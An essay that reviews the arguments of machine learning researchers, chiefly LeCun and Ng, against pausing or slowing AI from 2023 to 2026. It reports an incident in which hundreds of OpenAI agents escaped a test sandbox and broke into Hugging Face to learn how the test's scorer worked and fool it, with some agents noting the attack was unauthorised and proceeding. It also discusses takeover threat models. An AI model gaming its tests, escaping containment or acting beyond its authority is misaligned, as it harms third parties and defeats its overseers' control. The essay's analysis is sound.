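# Machine learning researchers who publicly opposed pausing AI

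## Which pause proposals did researchers oppose, and who objected?

Since March 2023, several prominent machine learning researchers have publicly opposed proposals to pause or slow the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng are the best known of them. They first objected to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. Two months later, LeCun and Ng dismissed a one-sentence warning, signed by hundreds of their colleagues, that AI might cause human extinction. In autumn 2026, both repeated their case, this time against the heads of leading AI companies, who had begun to call for slower development.

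Other opponents did not necessarily share LeCun and Ng's reasons, and some take the danger from AI very seriously. Which proposal a critic had in mind also matters, because a six-month halt, a statement of concern and a managed slowdown are quite different requests.

### The pause letter

The physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute, which Fortune (2023) described as among the most vocal organisations calling for AI regulation. The institute dates its letter 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the strongest publicly available large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce text).

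The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all laboratories to immediately pause training of any system more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every key developer. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also wanted new regulators, outside audits, liability for harm caused by AI, public funding for safety research and a way to track large pools of computing power.

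The proposed pause was narrower than much of the commentary suggested. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), Future of Life Institute staff explained that it would not affect products already on the market and would apply only to the few developers able to train systems more powerful than GPT-4. They proposed the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a system's power but gave no threshold, and OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation GPT-4 took, so outsiders could not have known exactly which training runs the pause covered. The staff also conceded that the governance measures would take longer than six months, so the six-month pause looks more like a first step than a deadline for completing them.

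Institute staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, among others. Both signed it, as did Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus. Mila, the Montreal research institute Bengio founded, confirmed that he signed in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

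Published signature counts vary because the number kept growing. Fortune reported just over 1,100 on 29 March 2023; the institute's page now shows 31,810. The early lists also included forged signatures, because someone shared the letter on social media before its planned release and pranksters added people who had never seen it, including LeCun. By 31 March the institute had tightened its checks, and it vouched for the names at the top of the list. That assurance matters more than the total because the argument that followed was largely about which experts supported the letter, and none of the leading laboratories paused.

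### The extinction statement and the 2026 slowdown call

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the extinction statement, a one-sentence declaration that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Because it proposes no halt, law or threshold, people who disagreed about policy could easily sign it. The signatories included the heads of the companies at which the pause letter had been aimed, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

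Three years later, some of the same executives asked for a policy, following a statement by AI company staff. In that statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published in July, 1,386 employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, so that it would be possible to slow down if necessary. Fortune (2026) named Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories.

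The 2026 slowdown call itself began on 12 September with an essay by Amodei. He had two worries. AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks without constant supervision) had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asked for three things:

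- Every company that builds frontier models, the most capable models of their time, should give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Frontier companies in democratic countries should agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Competition law makes some such agreements risky, so Amodei wanted a US antitrust waiver, as Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reported.
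- Democratic governments should try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, so far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm that they have. He explicitly said it does not mean halting training or technical progress.

Altman asked for less, at least at first. Reece (2026), in *Pacing the frontier*, reproduced a post from the same day in which Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. A day later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), Altman accepted that the shift towards safety would have a cost. Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* recorded that he also backed independent auditors and shared standards, while insisting that pacing does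 not mean an end to innovation. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted Musk, whose company xAI competes with both, as writing "Dario is right", an endorsement that included no plan.

President Trump dismissed the idea within two days. *Trump calls the people asking to slow AI down a negative force* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted him as saying that "whoever wins with AI wins". The executives went further in late November. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Altman now wanted limits on how far AI systems could exceed human intelligence, which could loosen as confidence in safety grew. Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks and would in future wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

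A researcher could therefore reject the pause letter and accept everything in the 2026 slowdown call without contradiction. LeCun and Ng rejected both.

### LeCun and Ng

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, the method behind today's language models. In 2023 he was chief AI scientist at Meta. According to AlgeriaTech, he left in November 2025, after twelve years, to found AMI Labs. Ng also comes from deep learning research but has spent more of his career teaching and building companies. He co-founded Google Brain, Google's deep learning team, and Coursera, an online course platform. He later started DeepLearning.AI, which teaches people to build AI systems.

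After someone forged LeCun's signature on the letter, he first responded on Twitter, "Nope. I did not sign this letter. I disagree with its premise." He followed this with a parody in which the Catholic Church of 1440 demands a six-month moratorium on the printing press.

In a Twitter thread on 29 March 2023, Ng called the moratorium "a terrible idea" and pointed to new uses of AI in education, health care and food. He saw no realistic way to stop every team from building larger models unless governments stepped in, and he thought it would be awful policy for governments to pause technologies they don't understand. He also wrote that AI has risks, and he recommended rules on transparency and auditing as more practical than a pause.

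On 7 April the two held a live online discussion titled "Why the 6-month AI Pause is a Bad Idea", where they argued that governments should regulate products but not research.

In response to the extinction statement, LeCun said that superhuman AI was nowhere near the top of the list of existential risks, largely because it did not exist yet, and that debating its safety was premature before anyone had a basic design for an AI as capable as a dog. Ng listed the next pandemic, climate change and asteroids as the threats he worried about, expected AI to help with all of them, and concluded that AI development should go faster. In 2015 he had already compared work on preventing evil AI to work on overpopulation on Mars. Both men's case against a pause therefore rests partly on a factual judgement that dangerous AI is remote. If that judgement is wrong, that part of their case fails, though Ng's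 doubts about enforcement would still apply.

### Critics who objected for other reasons

Some of the sharpest criticism in March 2023 came from researchers who wanted more regulation of AI companies. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the harms of ever larger language models. The title refers to their view that these models put together likely sequences of words without understanding what they mean. The institute cited that paper first to support its claim that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" poses profound risks.

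The four replied on 31 March that the letter's talk of powerful digital minds was hype, and that it distracted from how companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without consent, flooding the public sphere with synthetic text and images, and concentrating power. They wanted companies to be legally required to disclose their training data and model designs, synthetic media to be clearly labelled, and whoever builds and deploys a system to be responsible for its safety. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly complained that week that speculative dangers were crowding out real ones.

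The signatories did ask about propaganda and lost jobs, and they called for watermarks and liability. Bender and her colleagues said they agreed with several of the recommendations. The institute's staff answered the same day that discrimination, misinformation and concentrated economic power also deserved work, and that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive". So the two sides were close on regulation, but they disagreed about what language models are. The critics were also right that a temporary halt on systems more powerful than GPT-4 does nothing about harms from GPT-4 itself.

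The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had a different complaint, that the reasoning was incomplete. Aaronson, a professor at the University of Texas at Austin, was then on leave at OpenAI to work on AI safety, so he had inside knowledge, but his employer also stood to lose from a pause. In a blog post of 30 March entitled "If AI scaling is to be shut down, let it be for a coherent reason", he asked the signatories whether their rationale would have applied equally to the printing press, radio or the internet, why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years, and how anyone would know that it was safe to resume. He also asked those who had recently mocked GPT models as unimpressive how they could now call them dangerous. If the trouble was that GPT-4 was too stupid, he argued, a smarter successor ought to be safer.

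The question about resuming was a fair one, because the signatories had set a minimum length for the pause and a very demanding standard of safety but had no method for showing that a system met that standard. Read strictly, the letter could have justified an indefinite halt. Aaronson's last question applied to fewer people than it seemed to, because one can want a pause without believing that extinction is near. Marcus, for one, had long described language models as unreliable, and he signed because companies were deploying unreliable systems to millions of people. He said at the time that superintelligence was not his immediate worry.

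### Opposing a pause while accepting the risk

It is also common to oppose a pause while taking the risk of extinction seriously. In April 2023 Altman complained that the pause letter lacked technical nuance about where a pause was needed, and in May he signed the extinction statement. Amodei signed it too, but in a 2026 essay he wrote that the 2023 pause proposal "made little sense". He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers would have had little to study during a pause. In November 2026, even while proposing legal speed limits, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Both men run companies that a pause would have hurt, so their objections need more scrutiny than a disinterested critic's, but those objections cannot have rested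 on the belief that AI is harmless. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky also declined to sign the pause letter, because he thought six months was far too short.

Hinton is the most telling case because he had no company to protect. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, Bengio signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023, LeCun signed neither, and Hinton signed only the extinction statement. Hinton gave two reasons for not signing the pause letter. When he left Google at the start of May 2023, he told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly before he quit. The next day he told CNN that, although he thought the danger was grave, he did not think progress could be stopped, since China would carry on if America stopped. This second reason, an objection about enforcement, carries more weight because he gave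 it once he was free to speak.

In autumn 2025, however, Hinton signed a different text from the institute, the Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

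## Why did they think a pause was a mistake?

LeCun and Ng made their fullest joint case in the online conversation of 7 April 2023, and Ng condensed it for his newsletter the following week. In *Time to Push Back on AI Pessimism*, Ng (2023) wrote that the proposal rested on unrealistic premises about harm and was unworkable unless governments intervened. Government intervention, he argued, would be even worse for competition and innovation. He also thought a pause would slow valuable work and do little good, because six months is a short time on a journey of decades.

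Both men accepted that AI already causes problems. Ng listed bias, lost jobs and concentrated power, and LeCun agreed that AI systems needed to become more factual and easier to control. They disagreed with the signatories about how close the worst dangers were and what would reduce them. Much of what they said on both points can now be checked against events in 2026. Their claims about enforcement and what would be lost by delaying are harder to check.

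### Dangerous AI is far off

LeCun said there was "no question" in his mind that machines would equal or surpass human intelligence in every domain within the next few decades. But he thought language models were nowhere near that point and would not reach it just by growing larger.

LeCun argued that people mistake fluency for intelligence. In his view, a model trained almost entirely on text has a superficial grasp of the world, which is why it can produce convincing nonsense. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, yet no company had built a car that could drive itself anywhere. A language model learns from around a trillion words, which would take a person reading eight hours a day some 22,000 years. LeCun concluded that these models do not learn as people do. He also pointed out that no robot could clear a dinner table and load the dishwasher, as any ten-year-old can, and said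 that language models "can't really plan at all" because they only reproduce plans they have stored.

LeCun called the safety debate premature, asking how anyone could design seat belts for a car that did not exist. Ng expected it to take perhaps 30 to 50 years to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at intellectual work generally. He could not see how a six-month pause would help with the next 49 and a half years.

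LeCun had a separate reason not to worry, which he had set out four years earlier in an article with the neuroscientist Tony Zador. He said the drive to dominate belongs to social species such as humans and does not come with intelligence. Engineers would choose an AI system's objectives, and he thought it very unlikely that people clever enough to build a superintelligence would be unable to give it good objectives.

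However, most people who worry about losing control of AI fear a system that pursues a badly chosen goal very effectively, even if it has no will to dominate. They worry that it would acquire money, computers or passwords along the way, because those help with almost any goal. Such a system would not need to be good at everything either, since it could break into a computer network without being able to load a dishwasher.

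LeCun has since narrowed his claim about what language models lack. At a meeting on industrial AI in Seoul on 12 October 2026, he repeated that no robot could do what an untrained ten-year-old can and that fully self-driving cars did not exist. But according to Nam (2026), in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*, he also said that language models excel at predictable sequences such as computer code and mathematics. In a Korean report of the same event, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, 박 (2026) writes that LeCun said today's AI only replays knowledge people have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software.

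Those are very large exceptions. Proving a new theorem takes more than reciting an old one, and AI companies use software to build better AI, the process Amodei wanted to slow down.

The claim about planning has held up less well. About 700 agents took part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and OpenAI took about a week to find out that its own agents were responsible. The research groups METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and found that the main purpose was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked in order to fool it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

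In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, described more than 1,000 agents working together on complex projects that continued after individual agents had finished their runs. A stored plan cannot explain this, so the unqualified claim that language models cannot plan is wrong, at least for work done on computers.

LeCun could fairly reply that the agents still plan badly. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that they misunderstood how their test worked. OpenAI's scorer did not run the check they were trying to defeat, so their effort gained them nothing. They also got in each other's way. This fits LeCun's complaint that language models are poor at predicting the consequences of their own actions, but a system with that weakness and the skills to break into other companies is still worrying.

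His claims about the physical world have held up better, at least by his own account of robots and cars. His 2023 forecast that new designs would replace models like GPT-4 and be much easier to control has yet to come true. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still large language models. His company is working on an alternative called a world model, a system that learns to predict how an action will change its surroundings. *图灵奖得主杨立昆* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 金融界, noted that the approach is still unproven in complicated real environments.

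Other senior researchers still share his view that talk of superintelligence goes far beyond the evidence. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley who now works in Paris, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is "a science-fiction term" and that it does harm when it dominates public debate. In Seoul, LeCun likewise called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity. Few supporters of a slowdown would dispute that current AI lacks this ability, because they are worried about the systems that come next.

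### Engineers make technology safe by building it

LeCun's second argument came from the history of machines. Early cars had poor brakes and no seat belts, and roads had no traffic signals. Engineers and governments fixed these problems as they learnt what went wrong. Aviation developed in the same way, and an agency eventually took responsibility for aircraft safety. LeCun saw "no intrinsic qualitative difference" between AI and earlier technologies. He thought the authorities should stop a product if a small trial showed real harm, but that stopping research would only deprive engineers of knowledge they need to make AI safer. He called the idea of stopping research a new wave of obscurantism.

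Ng pointed to recent progress, noting that companies had begun training their models to follow instructions and that the newer models produced much less toxic text than GPT-3 had. He thought putting more effort into safety research was more constructive than a blanket pause.

LeCun still held this view in June 2026, when he used the aviation comparison again, this time against political scientist Francis Fukuyama's proposal for a treaty banning superintelligence. Alcolea (2026), in *Yann LeCun, padrino de la IA*, quoted him that month as saying that anyone who blocks an AI because they believe it is dangerous is living in medieval obscurantism. In Seoul he said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets.

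Ng made the same point more precisely in his *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* of December 2023. He distinguished a technology, such as the electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or a car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a two-horsepower one, but either could run machinery in a bioweapons laboratory, so he favoured regulating weapons and medical devices rather than motors. He thought the size of an AI model was an equally poor guide to its danger. By his definition, a model that engineers are testing in a company's data centre and that no customer can use yet is a technology rather than an application.

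The aviation comparison is weaker than it looks. Aviation authorities today approve a new design before it carries passengers, and even test flights need their permission. Learning from accidents also works only if the accidents are limited. After a plane crash, there are still people to improve the next plane. People who fear extinction think that AI's worst accident might not leave anyone to learn from it, so the comparison works only if they are wrong.

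The line between research and products was also unclear from the start. During the conversation, LeCun complained that OpenAI had moved from research to product development, and he conceded that stopping product development was "a question". The pause letter was aimed at OpenAI and the few companies like it, so by his own classification, much of the work it would have halted was not research.

Some supporters of the letter had cited the 1975 Asilomar conference, at which biologists agreed on containment rules for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Ng approved of those rules because a new pathogen might escape from a laboratory and no government could switch it off. He saw no realistic risk that AI would escape. He said that would require an AGI able to outsmart billions of people, which he considered implausible for decades and perhaps centuries. Governments could also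 order companies to shut down their servers.

The agents that got out in July 2026 did not have to outsmart billions of people. OpenAI's staff said that most of the activity came from a research model they had never meant to release, which they were running in an internal evaluation. Ng would have classed that model as technology and LeCun as research, so rules that applied only to products would not have covered it, even though the harm reached another company.

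That part of their argument has failed. By Ng's own test, research that can escape needs containment rules. This does not justify halting all research, since a government can require secure test facilities while the work continues. Ng was also right that people can switch AI off, but OpenAI began stopping the test runs only after its staff noticed and understood what was happening.

### How LeCun explains the 2026 incidents

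LeCun thinks the incidents support him. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that they were "totally preventable" and that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed the sandboxes, the isolated environments in which companies test agents, which he said were leaky and horribly designed by people who did not understand cybersecurity. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, similarly blamed OpenAI's management. In Seoul, LeCun gave much the same explanation for recent AI-related attacks on South Korean financial firms.

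There is a lot of truth in this. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards, and one of its teams had seen an agent reach the internet without permission in late May. Better isolation would probably have prevented the attack.

LeCun's claim that the agents did exactly what people had asked is much harder to accept. OpenAI said "no human directed" their actions. Some agents even noted in their written reasoning that attacking an outside company was arguably unauthorised, and then went ahead. LeCun is right only in the loose sense that they were trying to pass the test they had been given. But a system that pursues a high score by means its designers never intended is a standard example of the problem that safety researchers worry about. The agents' behaviour also counts against LeCun's confidence in 2023 that people able to build very capable AI could give it good objectives.

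Cotra drew nearly the opposite lesson. She told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that focusing only on secure test environments is a "losing battle", because agents will be much more capable in six months and, if their motives are the same, will try hard to find the remaining holes. METR therefore wants companies to investigate what drives such behaviour and how it arises in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

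Those numbers are not conclusive, since poor security throughout the industry would also produce many incidents. METR's evidence is limited too, because the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, one of which had taken part in the attack, to sort through the records. Still, the two explanations are compatible, and Cotra's covers more of what happened, because weak sandboxes explain how the agents got out but not why they tried so hard to find a way.

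LeCun has conceded part of this. According to 金融界, he said in Seoul that users can trick language models into ignoring their safety rules. He added that it is hard to constrain the models completely using only fine-tuning, the additional training companies use to shape a model's behaviour. He wants future systems to check each planned action against safety constraints before carrying it out. He admitted this is not simple but considers it an engineering problem.

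Companies are already deploying language models as agents, while the replacement that LeCun considers safer is still under development. Someone who accepts both of his points could reasonably conclude that the current agents should spread more slowly until the replacement is ready. LeCun does not draw that conclusion, apparently because he expects progress to be gradual, with no sudden leap to an AI that could dominate people. If he is wrong about that, his technical criticisms of language models are reasons for caution.

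### Nobody could enforce a pause

Ng's objection about enforcement does not depend on how dangerous AI is. He had already raised it on Twitter, and in the conversation he added that companies and countries were competing too hard for laboratories to slow down voluntarily. VentureBeat quoted him as saying that a government-imposed pause would cause "significant harm".

The first half of this argument has held up. None of the leading laboratories paused in 2023, and some signatories had never expected them to. In 2026, Amodei's plan still depended on agreements between companies and between governments. Anthropic's delay to its next model shows that a company can slow itself down, but the delay does not bind its competitors.

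The second half is weaker. The signatories had asked for a government moratorium as a fallback, so their plan already accounted for the point that a pause would need governments. Ng also weakened his own case when he said that governments could make companies shut down their servers, because a government with that power can also forbid a training run. This is particularly true for the biggest models, which LeCun acknowledged take a great deal of computing power to train. The real difficulty is that a national law cannot bind foreign laboratories. No government imposed a pause, so it is unknown whether a compulsory one would have done more harm than good.

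### Delay has a cost, and Ng thinks the risk is tiny

Finally, Ng argued that people lose something whenever progress stops, because a model better than GPT-4 would improve all the applications people were already building. LeCun returned to the printing press, which contributed to religious wars in Europe but also spread science and the Enlightenment. He said the Ottoman Empire stopped the press and became an intellectual backwater.

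The pause would have left existing products alone, so the downside would have been a delay of about six months in getting better ones. That could be serious for someone waiting for a new medicine. But it is hard to argue both that six months is too short to matter for safety and that it is long enough to do great harm. Extinction, unlike the delay, would be permanent, so how much delay is worth accepting depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

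Ng gave the Senate forum a number. He imagined an AI takeover within the next 100 years, divided it into three steps and estimated each one:

- One of the world's top AI systems goes rogue and, deliberately or by accident, adopts a goal that involves wiping out humanity: less than 1 in 1,000.
- Other leading AI systems fail to identify it and to raise the alarm or stop it: less than 1 in 100.
- The rogue system gains the ability to kill everyone, for instance by getting access to nuclear weapons: less than 1 in 100.

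Multiplying these together gives 1 in 10 million. Ng said the calculation was hypothetical and some of its assumptions were debatable, but he believed the risk was "vanishingly small".

About eight billion people are alive, so a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction over a century amounts to about 800 expected deaths, and almost any useful technology would be worth that risk. A 1 per cent chance amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Ng's case against delay is therefore very strong if his estimate of 1 in 10 million is roughly right, and much weaker if the chance is really 1 per cent.

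An error that large is easier to make than it sounds. Multiplying the probabilities works only if you estimate each one assuming the earlier steps have already happened, and the steps are probably connected. An AI that can evade every other system is also more likely to be able to gain access to weapons. Someone who put the three steps at 10, 50 and 20 per cent would get a total of 1 per cent, and there is no record of past takeovers to show which guesses are better. Ng's figure also covers only one route to extinction, so the total risk must be at least somewhat higher.

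The July break-in weakens some of his reasons. He argued that advanced AI systems already know that people want them to obey the law and avoid harm, but several of OpenAI's agents recognised that they were probably exceeding their authority and carried on. He also expected other AI systems to help stop a rogue one, but hundreds of agents joined in. However, none of the agents was trying to kill anyone, and because most were copies of the same model, their behaviour is weak evidence of how a rival company's system would act.

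Ng expected colleagues to give higher figures, and he cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that people overestimate the chance of a disaster they can easily picture. That finding is a good reason to distrust alarming numbers, including Cotra's. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the July incident felt more than 50 per cent of the way to a full AI takeover. She based this figure on personal judgement, without a calculation. One reader asked why OpenAI had not simply disconnected the test machines from the internet.

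But Cotra also made a prediction that people can check fairly soon. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of setting up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. Nobody will be able to check Ng's estimate of 1 in 10 million in the same way, because humanity would be almost as likely to survive the next 100 years if the risk were 1 in 10.

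## Do extinction warnings spread fear and help the largest companies?

If Ng is right that the chance of extinction is about 1 in 10 million, warnings about it are a false alarm. He and LeCun say these warnings frighten people needlessly and distract governments from real problems. They also accuse large AI companies of using the fear to obtain rules that keep smaller rivals out.

### Fear and distraction

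In his Senate statement, Ng said some students were staying out of AI because they did not want to contribute to human extinction. He considered their staying out a loss to them and to society. He also worried that talk of catastrophe might keep Congress and the White House, which have limited time for AI, from dealing with products that were already risky. He gave no figures for either effect.

LeCun was blunter, telling Forlini in October 2026 that it is "incredibly destructive for everybody" when Altman and Amodei say AI could kill everyone, because it terrifies the public and is terrible marketing for the industry. He also blamed effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good and have long worried about AI. He said its followers inside AI companies suffer from "paranoia" and make bad decisions as a result.

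Some people in the field are distressed. Forlini cited a *Financial Times* report that staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Security Institute had sought counselling, taken time off or spoken publicly about their distress because they feared their work could cause serious harm. But many of them work closely with the most advanced systems, so publicity is unlikely to be the main cause of their fear. A correct medical diagnosis may also distress a patient. Whether the fear is a reason to stop warning people depends mostly on whether the danger is real.

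In a 2025 PNAS paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans before collecting data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias. Overall, participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe.

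This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry. But the experiments used a few headlines rather than years of news coverage, and Ng was talking about Congress, whose time is limited. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. At least one legislature has considered both kinds of risk. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, pointed out that a single paragraph of the European Union's AI Act covers disinformation and cyberattacks as well as loss of control over AI.

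### How rules can keep small companies out

Ng argues that warnings of catastrophe make voters and politicians want rules, and that these rules help large companies. Licences, audits and reporting duties create fixed costs that are much the same for a small company as for a large one. The large company can easily afford them, but the small one may give up, which leaves the large company with fewer competitors.

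Ng told the senators that some large companies were hyping fear to get rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He thought they especially wanted to avoid competing with open-source software, which anyone can use and modify. He added that non-profits can raise money by fighting imaginary threats and that individuals can earn speaking fees, though he accepted that some people giving warnings are sincere. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, made the same complaint about Amodei's proposals, on the grounds that a ten-person start-up, unlike Anthropic, cannot afford staff to handle complex rules.

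Suppose complying with a new law costs every developer $5 million a year. The figures are invented, but they show how much the design of the law matters:

| Annual revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law starts at $500 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.005% of revenue | 0.005% of revenue |
| $1 billion | 0.5% of revenue | 0.5% of revenue |
| $10 million | 50% of revenue | nothing |

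Without a revenue threshold, the burden as a share of revenue is 10,000 times larger for the smallest company than for the largest. A threshold exempts the smallest company, which gives it a slight advantage. New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 both set the threshold at $500 million. In this example, a company that has just crossed it would pay 1 per cent of its revenue, which is annoying but unlikely to put it out of business.

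In a 2026 post on X, Amodei cited such exemptions to answer the charge of regulatory capture, the shaping of rules to serve the companies they cover. He wrote that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, completely exempts companies below the threshold. This slightly overstates the exemption, because the law also places lighter duties on smaller companies that train very large models. But few small companies can afford to train one, so Ng's argument is much weaker against SB 53 than against a general licensing system.

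Revenue is a rough measure of a company's size. Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 but had no product to sell, so a revenue threshold would treat it as a small start-up.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for others to run and change, are a harder problem. Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, so the threshold does not exempt it. If the rules made publishing too risky or expensive for Meta, start-ups that build on its free models would lose them, even if the law did not apply to the start-ups themselves. A small developer could also publish a dangerous model while remaining exempt, and nobody can take a model back once others have downloaded it.

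In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with an exemption for weaker ones. This would cover a small developer with a dangerous model, but it brings back part of the problem Ng raised. Anthropic acknowledges in the same statement that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open-weight models. A capable open model might therefore fail a test that an equally capable closed model passed, and the requirement could in effect ban the best open models, even though no one had asked for a ban. If those models would help someone make a biological weapon, a ban might be the right result.

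Ng would instead regulate applications, with stricter rules for those that reach more people. He compared a company whose AI chats with 100 million users to a research project testing on 100, and wanted much more transparency from the company. This approach suits disinformation and manipulation, where the harm grows with the audience. It works less well for a biological weapon, which takes only one determined user, or for the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had never released. The reach of an open-weight model is also hard to measure, since users can run it on their own computers.

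### Licences and pauses help different companies

A company that already has a licence can keep selling while a newcomer waits for permission. Ng's concern had a basis, since Altman proposed an agency to license the most capable models when he testified to the Senate in May 2023. But Altman also said the rules should spare smaller companies and open-source projects.

The pause letter would have had almost the opposite effect. It would have stopped only developers about to train something more powerful than GPT-4, while everyone behind them could have continued up to that level. A rival 12 months behind the leader could have used a six-month pause to halve the gap, so companies that were behind had a reason to like the idea. Musk signed the letter the same month he incorporated xAI, which did not yet have a model. The capture argument is therefore a good objection to badly designed licences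 but a poor one to the pause letter.

The 2026 slowdown call could help or hurt the largest companies. In his post on X, Amodei said he would slow only the very best models, which he thought would hurt leading companies and help challengers, including open-weight developers. But in his September essay he wrote that coordinated pacing would give leading developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

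Both statements can be true if the leaders keep their relative positions while companies further back gain on all of them. Such an agreement would also spare the leaders some of the expense of racing one another, which is a good reason to examine any exemption from competition law carefully. The effect on smaller companies depends on how the limit is set, which the general idea of pacing leaves open. Challengers would benefit if the limit applied only to whoever is in front, but a limit at a fixed level of capability would eventually stop them too.

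### Does the 2026 slowdown call confirm the accusation?

Ng thinks they do. In September 2026 he told Bloomberg TV that extinction warnings were "much more science fiction than science", and that the industry was once again stoking fear to win publicity and shape regulation. But Constantin traced the new wave of warnings to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused his former employers of gambling with people's lives. His post reached 150 million views, and the outlet's reporting found that people were imitating it rather than coordinating a campaign. It also seems unlikely that the company would seek publicity by having a researcher resign and denounce it.

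LeCun's accusation was more personal, aimed at Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Faisal (2026), in *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*, quoted LeCun as writing in November that Amodei had always been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal". LeCun also said Amodei wanted to stay in control and had left OpenAI because he would not have been in control there.

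LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei telling Congress in 2023 that nobody can monitor or withdraw a model after its weights are public. That is true, and saying so is not asking for a ban. Anthropic had already said in July that it had never advocated one. However, the measures it does support would also help it commercially. It wants to restrict chip sales to China and stop industrial-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Both would hold back Chinese companies, many of which publish open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's models. Anthropic's stated reason is national security, and the measures could serve that purpose too.

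LeCun's criticisms are also in tension with one another. In October he told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes the warnings, but by November he was describing a plan to gain control. People can sincerely hold false beliefs that benefit them, but LeCun has not offered evidence of a deliberate plan. His complaint about terrible marketing is also hard to reconcile with Ng's claim that companies spread fear for publicity.

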